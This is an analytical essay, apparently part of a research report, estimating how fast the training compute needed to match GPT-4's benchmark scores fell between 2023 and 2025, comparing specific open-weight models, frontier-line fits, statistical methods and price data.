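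Meta's model scored 87.3% on MMLU, 89.0% on HumanEval, 96.8% on GSM8K and 51.1% on GPQA, all above GPT-4's published scores. Meta was aiming at newer models than the GPT-4 of March 2023, and compared its own with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is three index points above the original GPT-4, so some of its 3.8×10^25 operations of training compute went toward ability beyond what matching the original GPT-4 required.

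Meta also chose a dense model because it expected mixture-of-experts training to be less stable, and it kept post-training fairly simple for the same reason. The 405B model's training compute is what one well-funded developer used in 2024, and it may be much more than was needed.

Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2 a day later. It scores 127.6 on the index, and Epoch AI puts its compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, the same as GPT-4's. This estimate is much less certain than the one for Llama 3.1 405B, as Epoch AI labels it "Likely", meaning within a factor of ten. With 123 billion parameters, the model would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, nearly twice as many as Meta used. If Mistral AI used 15 trillion, the compute was only about half of GPT-4's.

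A third large open model from the summer of 2024 is Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June. Training it took about 1.8×10^25 FLOP, 14% less than GPT-4. It narrowly beat GPT-4 on GSM8K, with 92.3%, but scored lower on MMLU, with 82.6%.

These models did have fewer parameters than GPT-4. Erdil (2024) noted in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the best open-weight models of December 2024, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, were ahead of the original GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis's index. If the leaks are right, GPT-4 has roughly fifteen times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2. But halving a model's parameters while doubling its training tokens leaves the training compute unchanged. It does make the model cheaper to run, which is what developers wanted once GPT-4 and ChatGPT had brought them huge numbers of users. Reports that a model a tenth the size of GPT-4 has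 matched it are therefore little evidence of how much compute the smaller model took to train.

### The savings of late 2024

Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, two months after the first open-weight model matched GPT-4. The 72B model scores 129.4, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B, and took about a fifth as much compute to train. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also describes the two models as equal in performance. The 72B model took 37% as much compute as GPT-4.

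The smaller Qwen2.5 models were trained on the same 18 trillion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The 14B version used 8% of GPT-4's compute. Abdin and colleagues found that it beat GPT-4's published scores on GPQA and HumanEval but fell more than six points short on MMLU. Neither the 14B nor the 32B version has an index score, so it is hard to say whether either matches GPT-4 overall.

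On 6 December Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, which scored higher than GPT-4 on the index with a third of GPT-4's training compute. Phi-4 followed six days later and lowered the record for the least training compute needed to match GPT-4 by a factor of more than seven.

Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft pre-trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, most of them synthetic text written by other language models. Since a record-holder's compute is worth checking by hand:

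6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion = 8.4×10^23 FLOP

That is 10% below Epoch AI's figure of 9.3×10^23, close enough to rule out a large error. The lower figure is 4.0% of GPT-4's compute, and the higher one is 4.4%.

Llama 2 70B took 8.1×10^23 FLOP to train, almost the same as Phi-4, but Phi-4 came out seventeen months later and scores 18 index points higher. Phi-4 also did not fit a pattern that Epoch AI had found in earlier models. Most of those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA, and above that level scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Phi-4 was trained with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP and scored 56%, more than Llama 3.1 405B.

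Other developers soon passed GPT-4 with small budgets too, though none of them used as little as Microsoft:

- DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores 133.1 and took 16% of GPT-4's compute.
- Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 131.1, the same as Phi-4 to within a tenth of a point, and took 11%. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives a higher compute figure for it, 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which would be 16%.
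- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scores 133.1 and took 2.2×10^24 FLOP, or 10%.

Mistral Small 3 may also have reached GPT-4's scores. It has 24 billion parameters and was trained with 6% of GPT-4's compute, but it has no index score. Magistral Small 1.1, a later reasoning model from the same line, scores 133.2 on the index but has no compute estimate.

Among models in Epoch AI's data with a GPT-4-level index score, Phi-4 used the least compute and Llama 4 Maverick the second least. GPT-4 used about 23 times as much compute as Phi-4 and about 10 times as much as Maverick. Models from several developers working separately support a reduction of about tenfold, but the evidence for a much larger one comes only from Phi-4, which is unusual, and from models without index scores.

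### How firm the order of events is

If matching GPT-4 means scoring at least as high as the original version, the first open-weight models to match it used no less compute than GPT-4 did, and later ones used less. This order depends on some very small differences in score.

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came out in June 2024, about six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B. It used a seventh of GPT-4's training compute and scored 125.7, a quarter of a point too low to match GPT-4. With 0.3 more points, it would have been the first open-weight model to do so. DeepSeek-V2, released a month earlier, used a twentieth of GPT-4's compute and fell 1.6 points short. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4 runs from 121.5 to 134.0, so either model could in fact be as good as GPT-4.

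The choice of GPT-4 version matters even more. OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and Epoch AI scores it at 121.8, four points below the March version. Llama 3 70B was the first open-weight model to match the June score, in April 2024, with 38% of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek-V2 matched it less than three weeks later with 5%. On GPQA, where Epoch AI also used the June version, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% and GPT-4 scored 33%.

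The compute needed would be higher if GPT-4's true score were at the top of its range, 134, because neither Phi-4 nor the original DeepSeek-V3 would match it. In Epoch AI's data, the model that reached 134 with the least compute is Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025. It used 3.0×10^24 FLOP, a seventh of GPT-4's training compute.

The date when a model first matched GPT-4 with less compute is therefore uncertain by several months. It is safer to say that in spring 2024 a few developers had models close to GPT-4's scores, trained with 5% to 15% of its compute, and that by the end of the year at least two, Microsoft and DeepSeek, had clearly passed those scores with a similar share of the compute.

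### Models that pass one test and fail another

HumanEval is the easiest of GPT-4's scores to beat, so it makes the fall in compute look largest. Microsoft's phi-3-medium, from April 2024, was trained with less than 2% of GPT-4's compute and scored 67.8%, just above GPT-4's 67.0%. On MMLU it scored 77.9%, almost nine points below GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4 by more than five points on HumanEval but was 17 points behind on MMLU when both models were given the same number of solved examples in the prompt.

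GPT-4's score of 67.0% on HumanEval seems to be a poor measure of what it could do. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 68.0% in Meta's tests, though OpenAI had measured GPT-3.5 at 48.1% a year earlier. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 86.6%. Either the later versions had improved a great deal at short programming problems or the testers used more favourable setups, and in both cases beating 67.0% is weak evidence that a model matches GPT-4.

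The efficient models compare less well with GPT-4 on MMLU than on the index. Llama 3.3 70B missed GPT-4's score by 0.1 points, Qwen2.5-72B by 1.1 and Phi-4 by 1.6. Llama 3.1 70B's score moved by 2.4 points when Meta changed the prompt, so another setup might have put all three above GPT-4. But none of the three matched GPT-4 on the published MMLU scores, and by that measure alone, the compute needed to match it would appear to have fallen more slowly than the index suggests.

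Phi-4 has other weaknesses. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension and arithmetic, it scored 75.5, compared with GPT-4's 80.9. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer, it scored 63.0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 89.3, and Meta measured the January 2024 version of GPT-4 at 84.3. A user who needed answers in a fixed format would probably not consider Phi-4 a replacement for GPT-4.

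Gemma 3 27B scored lower than GPT-4 on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Its base model got 83.0% with five solved examples, and GPT-4 got 87.5%. The testers may have scored the answers differently, so this gap is less certain than the ones in Microsoft's table.

The largest gap is in factual recall. SimpleQA consists of short questions with one correct answer, such as a name or a date. Abdin and colleagues gave it to seven models:

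- GPT-4o answered 39.4% correctly.
- Llama 3.3 70B answered 20.9%.
- Qwen2.5-72B answered 10.2%, and GPT-4o mini 9.9%.
- Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, answered 7.6%.
- Qwen2.5-14B answered 5.4%.
- Phi-4 answered 3.0%.

They did not test the original GPT-4, so the size of its lead over Phi-4 is unknown, but it is probably not small. GPT-4 probably has several times as many parameters as GPT-4o, which Erdil estimates has around 200 billion, and larger models tend to store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this tendency to estimate the size of closed models from their factual capacity.

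Phi-4 was far better at mathematics and science than phi-3, the previous model of the same size, but it did worse on SimpleQA, possibly in part because it more often declines to answer when unsure. But Microsoft saw a hint of the same pattern before post-training. Phi-4's base model scored about nine points higher than phi-3 on MATH and eight to nine points higher on HumanEval, and about one point lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

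The compute savings are therefore real for reasoning, mathematics and programming, but much smaller for knowledge of the world. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the efficient models at recalling facts, took a third of GPT-4's compute rather than a twentieth. Since it answers only half as many SimpleQA questions as GPT-4o, there is no good evidence that anyone has matched GPT-4's factual recall with a small fraction of its compute. This hardly matters for some purposes, because a model can look facts up, but a model that has to work without a search tool needs enough parameters to store them.

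### The least compute known in 2026

Training Phi-4 took 9.3×10^23 FLOP, the lowest figure for any model with a GPT-4-level index score. Two later models took less and probably also match GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took between 6.5×10^23 and 7×10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, took 5.5×10^23 FLOP, one thirty-eighth of GPT-4's compute.

Epoch AI has no index score for gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the scores of larger models in the same families allow a rough guess. gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b and scores 140.8. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the 70B model took eleven times as much compute as the 8B model and scores 7 points higher. In the Llama 2 family, a tenfold difference in compute came with a 15-point difference in score. If gpt-oss-20b scores 7 to 15 points below gpt-oss-120b, its score is between about 126 and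 134, and the bottom of that range is level with GPT-4. The same reasoning gives about 125 to 133 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose larger counterpart scores 139.7.

In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It scores 144.9 on the index, 19 points above GPT-4. Since a model this small can score well above GPT-4, it is more plausible that Qwen3-30B-A3B at least matches it.

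Qwen 3.5 Flash may have taken less compute than Phi-4. Epoch AI has no estimate for it, but it has 3 billion active parameters, so Alibaba would have had to train it on about 52 trillion tokens to reach Phi-4's 9.3×10^23 FLOP. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Reinforcement learning could add a lot to the total, so this isn't certain.

Alibaba and Google released the other small models of spring 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B, in April. They don't help settle the minimum compute, because Epoch AI lists neither an index score nor a compute estimate for them. Gemma 4 31B is unlikely to have used the least compute, because with 31 billion parameters it would pass Phi-4's total after 5 trillion training tokens, and Google used 14 trillion for Gemma 3 27B.

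A small model can also take more compute than its size suggests. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists compute estimates for several small models. Qwen3-8B took 1.7×10^24 FLOP, well over twice as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B, because it is a dense model. Qwen3-4B took 8.6×10^23 FLOP, almost as much as Phi-4. SmolLM3-3B took 1.9×10^23 FLOP, but its listing gives no evidence that it is as good as GPT-4.

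Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model from April 2024, has the highest index score of the models in Epoch AI's data trained with less than 5×10^23 FLOP. Its training took 2.1×10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. It scored 121.3, nearly five points below the original GPT-4 but only half a point below the June 2023 version.

On the strictest reading, the least compute known to reach GPT-4's level in 2026 is therefore 9.3×10^23 FLOP, about 1/23 of what GPT-4 used. The figure is probably lower, at 5.5×10^23 FLOP, or about 1/38.

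The true minimum is likely to be lower still, because these developers were trying to make models that are cheap to run rather than to minimise training compute. They therefore trained small models on very large numbers of tokens. GPT-4 had about 46 training tokens for each active parameter, if the leaks are right. Phi-4 had about 700, and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 11,000. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research, this ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models have had about twenty times as much data per parameter as recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 guide to getting the most from a fixed amount of training compute. Extra tokens still improve a small model, but a larger model trained on fewer tokens would normally reach the same level with less training compute. A developer with a fixed compute limit and no concern about running costs could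 choose the larger model.

Developers also have little reason to stop at GPT-4's level any more. Alibaba used its efficiency gains to make a model with 3 billion active parameters that is far better than GPT-4, rather than to match GPT-4 with as little compute as possible. The lowest published compute for matching GPT-4 has hardly changed since August 2025, probably because no developer has since released a model that only just matches GPT-4 and disclosed the compute used to train it.

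## Calculating the yearly rate of decline

The least training compute known to reach GPT-4's level fell 23-fold between March 2023 and December 2024, or 38-fold by August 2025 if gpt-oss-20b counts as a match. Either figure implies a fall of roughly five or six times a year. Published estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, while the paper *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3× to 60×. Most of the disagreement comes from which models and scores researchers compare and how they convert the comparison into a rate.

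Estimates of the decline also use different units. If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, it falls by log10(r) orders of magnitude a year and halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months. It halves about every eight months at 3× a year, in under four months at 10×, and in about two months at 60×.

### The rate between two models

The simplest calculation needs only two models with equal scores:

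rate = (old compute / new compute)^(1/years)

Llama 3 70B came out 1.1 years after GPT-4, and its training compute, estimated from its parameter and token counts, was 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Dividing GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP by that figure and annualizing gives a decline of (2.1×10^25 / 6.3×10^24)^(1/1.1), or 3.0× a year. The rate varies greatly with the end point, and is 4.9× a year with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| End model | Years after GPT-4 | Compute (FLOP) | Yearly rate | GPT-4's index score |
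|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 | 6.3×10^24 | 3.0× | 3.3 points short |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.2 | 1.0×10^24 | 14× | 1.6 points short |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4 | 3.8×10^25 | 0.6× | Matched |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7 | 6.9×10^24 | 1.9× | Matched |
| Phi-4 | 1.7 | 9.3×10^23 | 5.9× | Matched |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.1 | 2.2×10^24 | 3.0× | Matched |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1 | 7.1×10^23 | 4.9× | No score, probably matched |
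| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4 | 5.5×10^23 | 4.6× | No score, probably matched |

Llama 3.1 405B took more compute than GPT-4, so a rate calculated from that model alone is below 1×. The catch-up rate uses the least compute known to match GPT-4, which cannot rise, so it was 1× on the day Meta released the model. In December 2024, Llama 3.3 70B raised the rate to 1.9×, and six days later Phi-4 raised it to 5.9×, although methods did not improve threefold in that time. The least compute known falls in jumps, so a rate calculated from two points depends heavily on whether the end point comes just before or just after a jump.

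DeepSeek-V2 gives the fastest rate in the table, but only if a model 1.6 points below GPT-4 counts as a match. Llama 3 70B scores even further below GPT-4, and using Epoch AI's compute estimate of 7.9×10^24 FLOP lowers its rate from 3.0× to 2.4×.

Errors in the compute estimates affect the yearly rate less when the interval between models is longer. If GPT-4 took twice the estimated compute, the rate to any later model is multiplied by 2^(1/years), where "years" is the interval between the two models. That nearly doubles the rate to Llama 3 70B but raises the rate to gpt-oss-20b by only a third, from 4.6× to about 6×.

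A long interval can mislead too. Spreading the 38-fold drop over the time up to December 2026 gives only 2.7× a year, which probably understates progress because developers no longer aim at GPT-4's level. It seems better to end the interval when the last record-holder came out.

### A line through the record-holders

If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, its logarithm falls in a straight line. The *efficiency frontier* consists of the models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. Fitting a line to all of them uses more of the evidence than calculating the rate from only two.

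Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and set thresholds at every fifth point on the index. For each threshold, Scher listed, in order of release, the models that scored at least that high, kept those that took less compute than all the earlier ones, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The main results use only compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" or "Likely".

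| Index threshold | First model in the line | Models in the line | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | Mar 2023 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | Mar 2023 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | Mar 2023 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | Jul 2024 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | Dec 2024 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | Jan 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | Jan 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | Feb 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | Aug 2025 | 2 | 2.1× |
| 55 | Aug 2025 | 2 | 11× |
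| 60 | Aug 2025 | 2 | 5.7× |

The median of these rates is 16× a year. MIRI also reports a weighted mean of 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title. To calculate it, Scher averaged the logarithms of the rates, using weights chosen by judgement. Thresholds with more models in the line got more weight, and the top three thresholds got none.

Leaving out the threshold at 45 and keeping the other weights lowers the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×. The line for that threshold starts with Grok 3, on which xAI spent an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a similar score and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. The median barely changes without this threshold, so it is the better summary.

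One reader objected that wasteful models, namely Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the results, and argued that catching up with a wasteful model needs a separate figure from catching up with an efficient one. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so the reader withdrew that objection. The reader still thought the method unreliable, because its results range from about 2× to 30,000× and change a lot with choices that should hardly matter. Including Epoch AI's "Speculative" estimates gives more than 10^16× a year for one threshold. Scher largely accepted that no particular number from the method deserves much confidence, and estimated the overall rate at 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The two agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up.

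### The line that starts with GPT-4

GPT-4 scores 21.5 on this version of the index, so 20 is the relevant threshold for GPT-4-level models. The lines at 5, 10 and 15 also start with GPT-4, but only because the data contain no weaker early model with both a score and a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has no compute estimate. Those three lines therefore start from more compute than their thresholds required, so they probably overstate the decline.

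At 20, eight of 51 eligible models set records between March 2023 and July 2025, and the line falls 8.6× a year, one of the slower rates in the table and about half the median. The rate is also fairly stable. Including "Speculative" compute estimates does not change it, and when Scher dropped one record-holder at a time and recalculated the frontier, it ranged from about 8× to 33×.

Keeping only the "Confident" estimates gives a decline of 40× a year, but that filter removes GPT-4. The line then starts in July 2024 with the release of Llama 3.1 405B, so it covers one year instead of more than two. It also starts unusually high, because Llama 3.1 405B used nearly twice GPT-4's training compute. The 40× figure therefore measures how quickly other developers improved on Llama 3.1 405B, and is weak evidence of how quickly they improved on GPT-4.

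Even 8.6× a year may be too high. Over the 28 months the line covers, it means a 150-fold drop, several times the drop from GPT-4 to Phi-4 or gpt-oss-20b. The last record-holder is almost certainly EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a model from the South Korean company LG. It has only 1.2 billion parameters and probably isn't as good as GPT-4 across the board. The Intelligence Index favours recent models, and some models score better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. Reasoning models have a further advantage, because Scher used their scores at the highest reasoning effort and their inference compute does not count as training compute.

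Ho and colleagues used nearly the same method with their own capability scale. They divided the scale into overlapping bands, took the first model in each band as the starting point, and fitted a line wherever at least three later models set records. Unlike Scher's thresholds, the bands have an upper limit, so they exclude models much better than the target.

The band that contains GPT-4, from 1.4 to 1.7, gives a decline of about 10× a year. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 overlaps two-thirds of that range but gives 300×. Across all ten bands, the results run from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. Ho and colleagues consider the method unreliable and put it in an appendix. To show how easily it can go wrong, they point out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month,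 it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

### Two Qwen models as a check

MIRI checked the 57× figure against two models from one developer. With a 10% allowance for post-training, Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train and Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8×10^23. That is an elevenfold drop in about 7.5 months, or about 46× a year. At 57× a year, the same drop should take 7.1 months. The newer model was also clearly better in its reasoning mode, so the comparison seems to support a rate this fast.

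Some of that advantage came from generating more tokens, since Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 60 million to complete the index, roughly seven times as many as Qwen2.5-72B. But the two base models also had similar scores before any reasoning training, so most of the saving in training compute appears to be real.

The 46× yearly figure depends on its starting point, Qwen2.5-72B, which did not hold the efficiency record for long. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Phi-4 beat it less than three months later with about an eighth of the compute, a drop equivalent to a factor in the thousands per year. Over the next four and a half months, from Phi-4 to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the compute fell by only about a quarter. The 46× figure averages the large drop and the slower decline after it, but leaves out most of the nearly two years between GPT-4 and that drop.

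The calculated rate depends as much on which developers are included as on the dates chosen. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tracked the least compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for random guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That is a low score, about half of what Llama 2 70B got. From January 2023 to March 2025, the compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Averaged over the whole period, these declines are about 6× and 60× a year. A larger pool of models is more likely to include an exceptionally efficient one, and also more likely to include one whose compute estimate is much too low.

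### Separating compute from everything else

Statistical models use many more data points, including models that never held a record. They need an assumption about how ability rises with compute. The main equation in the paper by Ho and colleagues is

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The constant k says how much capability extra compute adds. Everything else that makes a model better, such as improved methods or data, goes into b.

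If an old model and a new one have the same capability, then k log F_old + b_old = k log F_new + b_new. Rearranging gives

F_old / F_new = exp((b_new − b_old) / k)

so if b rises by Δb a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) a year.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta trained models of different sizes with much the same methods and data, so the differences in capability should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. They then calculated b for the leading models, leaving out distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. This gives an estimated decline of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

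| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain from ten times the compute | Yearly rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 units | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 units | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 units | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A small change in k has such a large effect because k determines both the size of b and the number b is divided by. The leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, while their compute grows about fivefold, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.20 × 1.61 = 0.32 units of the yearly gain and leaves 0.23 for b, so the rate is exp(0.23/0.20), about 3×. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 units and leaves 0.36 for b, so the rate is exp(0.36/0.12), about 20×. These rounded inputs nearly reproduce the published 4× and 20×.

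The estimate of k is based on only 12 models, and nobody has explained why the Llama 3.1 models give such a low value. Using every model with known compute gives a k of 0.22 and a rate of about 3× per year. This k is probably too high, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the fit credits compute with some of the gains from better methods. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20× per year. Adding the distilled models back gives 5× per year, and including them is better for measuring catch-up because developers who are catching up can use distillation.

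Ho and colleagues also measured how much capability rose among models trained with about the same compute. Near GPT-4's compute, it rose by 0.3 to 0.4 units a year. With k at 0.168, that corresponds to a 6× to 11× yearly decline in the compute needed, in line with the central estimate.

All these versions assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this form of equation because algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, a rate fitted to the largest models may not apply to the much smaller runs that now reach GPT-4's level.

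### Differences between developers

The figure of 3× a year often cited in discussions of AI progress comes from an earlier period. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It measured how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of newspaper articles, and fitted a scaling law in which a parameter or a token of data counts for more each year. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every two years and effective data doubled every year (invented numbers), effective compute would double every eight months.

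The study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). A later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval for the yearly factor to between 1.5 and 64. The study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it is mainly useful as history.

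The 2024 model treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data, and progress looks slower than it was. Progress looks faster than it was if those developers instead use less data because they can beat their rivals without it.

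There is some evidence for the second case. The exponent that relates loss to the amount of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so a value nine times too small makes the logarithm of the yearly growth factor nine times too large. A true rate of about 1.1× a year would then appear as 3×. Whitfill presents the calculation only as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. In the note's simulations, true growth of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% under a moderate positive correlation between data and methods, and as 93% under an equally strong negative one.

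The objection is weaker against a record of the lowest compute used to reach a given score, because that record tracks only the most efficient developer and doesn't depend on the others being equally efficient.

Mertens and colleagues related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to training compute, release period and developer. They estimated that progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the period from late 2022 to September 2023 and the period from July 2024 to March 2025, or about 3.5× a year measured between the midpoints. They also estimated that Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within a single company, efficient models got about 41 times as much out of their compute as inefficient ones.

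Those differences help explain why the record for the least compute needed to match GPT-4 depends so much on Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The compute an ordinary developer needed might have fallen by 3× or 4× a year while the record fell by 6×. The compute figures for several closed models in this study are rough outside estimates, but Mertens and colleagues found similar patterns without them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found less change. They used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the highest score normally attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, which means that the compute needed fell little and that the yearly rate for some skills may have been close to 1×. On mathematics, the limit kept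 rising. The least compute used to reach a given score could still have fallen, because their limit describes what good developers normally achieve and allows for a few exceptions.

Anson Ho, the lead author of both statistical papers, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho accepted that Whitfill's objection could be devastating to the 2024 result, but still thought a decline of several times a year was likely, because quite different methods all suggest it. Ho's best guess was 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This guess is about AI training in general, and Ho warned that it might change from day to day.

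### A comparison with GPT-3

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, its 2020 model, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's earlier non-reasoning models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same score. This estimate implies that the compute needed fell by 2× to 5× a year.

This comparison holds compute roughly constant and avoids the need to find two models with equal scores. It still requires an estimate of how scores rise with compute. Over five years, a 2× yearly decline compounds to a 32-fold saving, and a 5× yearly decline to about a 3,000-fold saving. The comparison also covers a longer period than the one since GPT-4 and relies on one benchmark. Part of gpt-oss-20b's advantage comes from inference compute, because it can reason at length before answering and GPT-3 could not.

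### Evidence from prices

Prices are much easier to observe than training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. The cost of achieving a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Competition can lower prices without technical progress, so they also looked at open-weight models alone, which any company can offer, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining decline was about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the result for GPQA Diamond at 3.22×, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×, and notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training.

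Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a faster fall in price of 13× a year across five benchmarks. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49× a year over the same period. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a fall of nearly 9× a year for everything else, including lower profit margins.

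Estimates of how fast the price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen conflict. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40× a year, and its estimates for other scores and benchmarks ranged from 9× to 900×. Gundlach and colleagues found a decline of only 1.7× a year for the lowest range of scores on such questions, which would include GPT-4's, and 31× for the highest. Their data begin a year later and exclude the first steep price cuts after GPT-4's release. Gundlach and colleagues also count the tokens a model uses, whereas Epoch's 40× figure uses the price per token, which makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are.

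Neither figure measures training compute. The price a user pays depends on the cost of running the model, the provider's profit and the length of the answers, so it can fall by a very different amount from training compute. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, Llama 3.3 70B matches the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for about $0.0014 a task, compared with $0.60. The price fell more than 400-fold, while the training compute fell only threefold. The 3× from prices and the 3× from pre-training may therefore agree by coincidence.

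### Ability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures how capable open base models are for their number of parameters. This "capability density" has doubled about every three months since 2023, so three months after the best model is released, one half its size can match it. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability would fall about 16-fold in a year.

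Training compute would fall as fast as parameter count only if the number of training tokens stayed the same, and that number has risen steeply. Phi-4 has a fifth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Microsoft trained it on five times as many tokens, so it took about as much compute to train. A 16-fold fall in parameters is therefore best read as an upper limit on the fall in training compute, at least for dense models trained on more and more data.

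The pattern also fails for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density had doubled every three and a half months for factual knowledge, as it did for reasoning, models of a given size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year on questions of fact. The observed gain was about 1.5 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero.

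### A range for GPT-4's level

The evidence suggests that the training compute needed for GPT-4-level scores on broad indexes fell by a factor of 3 to 10 a year from March 2023 to August 2025. The best single estimate is a factor of about 5.

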